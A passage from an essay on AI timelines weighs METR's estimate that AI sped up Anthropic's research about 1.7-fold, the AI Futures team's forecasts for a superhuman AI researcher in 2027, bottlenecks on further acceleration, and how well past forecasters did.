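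METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the old rate gives about 1.7, the speed-up that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The team then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

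| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly below 50%.

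The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several rely on data from one company over one year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

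### Whether AI research closes the remaining gaps

If AI speeds up AI research, progress may accelerate even on tasks where it is now slow. Toner and Chalmers both raised this possibility, and METR has measured what may be the start of this process.

The effect on lagging skills could be large. In the earlier example, a skill with a two-minute time horizon that doubles every 20 months takes about 17 years to reach week-long tasks. If research on that skill went twice as fast from now on, it would take eight and a half years, or less if the speed-up kept growing.

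An AI researcher might also find a method that improves many neglected skills at once. People learn to calm an angry supplier from a handful of bad phone calls, so learning from little data is possible. Two of the main reasons some skills lag are that they lack large datasets and automatic checks. A machine that learned as efficiently as people do would not need these for each task. This is the best argument that the last gaps will close, because it doesn't require developers to fix weaknesses one by one.

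Whether the process sustains itself depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose each generation makes research 25% faster. If the next generation requires 10% more work than the last, developing it takes about 12% less time. If it requires 40% more work, developing it takes about 12% more time, even though AI is helping more. A 1.7-fold speed-up shows that AI is helping a lot today, but we can't tell from it which of these cases the industry is in.

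Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Research at Anthropic still advances mainly through people working with AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

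Experiments also take time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right but overall progress was only 1.7 times as fast, then about 55% of the time an advance would take without AI must be spent on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. Even infinitely fast AI would then make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

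METR considers those self-ratings very weak evidence. If the true gain were threefold, the same calculation would give a limit of about 2.6 times. The calculation also assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments. AI with better research taste could learn more from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures model gives taste an important role. Since August, that model has also simulated the training of each new AI model, because a better method doesn't help until someone trains a model with it. This delay makes very fast progress less likely.

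The largest doubt concerns tasks without clear feedback. METR warns that its index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress on such work could become twice as fast while progress in teaching or negotiation barely sped up, so the gap between strong and weak skills would grow faster than before. Even a superhuman AI researcher would have to wait for results, as with the five-year business strategy mentioned earlier, unless it had a simulation that someone had checked against reality.

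These replies are stronger objections to AI catching up in 2027 or 2028 than to it ever catching up. Waiting years for each result slows progress but doesn't prevent it.

### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have often expected progress on hard intellectual tasks to come later than it did. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, describes as solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians need time to check so many proofs, but if even a few hold up, the forecast was about 19 years too late.

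The surveys' predicted date for machines to beat workers at every task also moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 rounds. People who follow AI closely also underestimated its effect on research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The date in Simon's 1965 prediction was far too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. FutureSearch notes that the two had moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones at the start of 2026. In November, Lifland and Kokotajlo's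 team concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasts that set a date too late can also be recognized as wrong sooner than forecasts that set it too early. If someone predicts a breakthrough for 2045 and it happens in 2026, the error is clear in 2026. If the breakthrough takes until 2080, nobody can call the forecast too early until 2045 has passed. Most long-range forecasts that people can grade today are therefore ones that set the date too late, so the record makes forecasters look more consistently pessimistic than they may be.

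Forecasters have been wrong about theorems and benchmarks, where developers had a clear target and could measure each improvement. The last tasks on which humans outperform AI will probably be ones that few people have tried to automate or even written a test for, and no forecaster has a track record on those. It would therefore be a mistake to make the forecast for the last task 19 years earlier because mathematics arrived 19 years early.

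The AI Futures forecasts can at least be tested soon. If no SAR exists by the end of 2028, the feedback is weaker than the team thinks, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development. If one does arrive, a useful measurement will be how quickly robots then improve at housework and models at counting. If they improve no faster than before, AI will have automated its own research without getting much closer to exceeding the best humans on every task.
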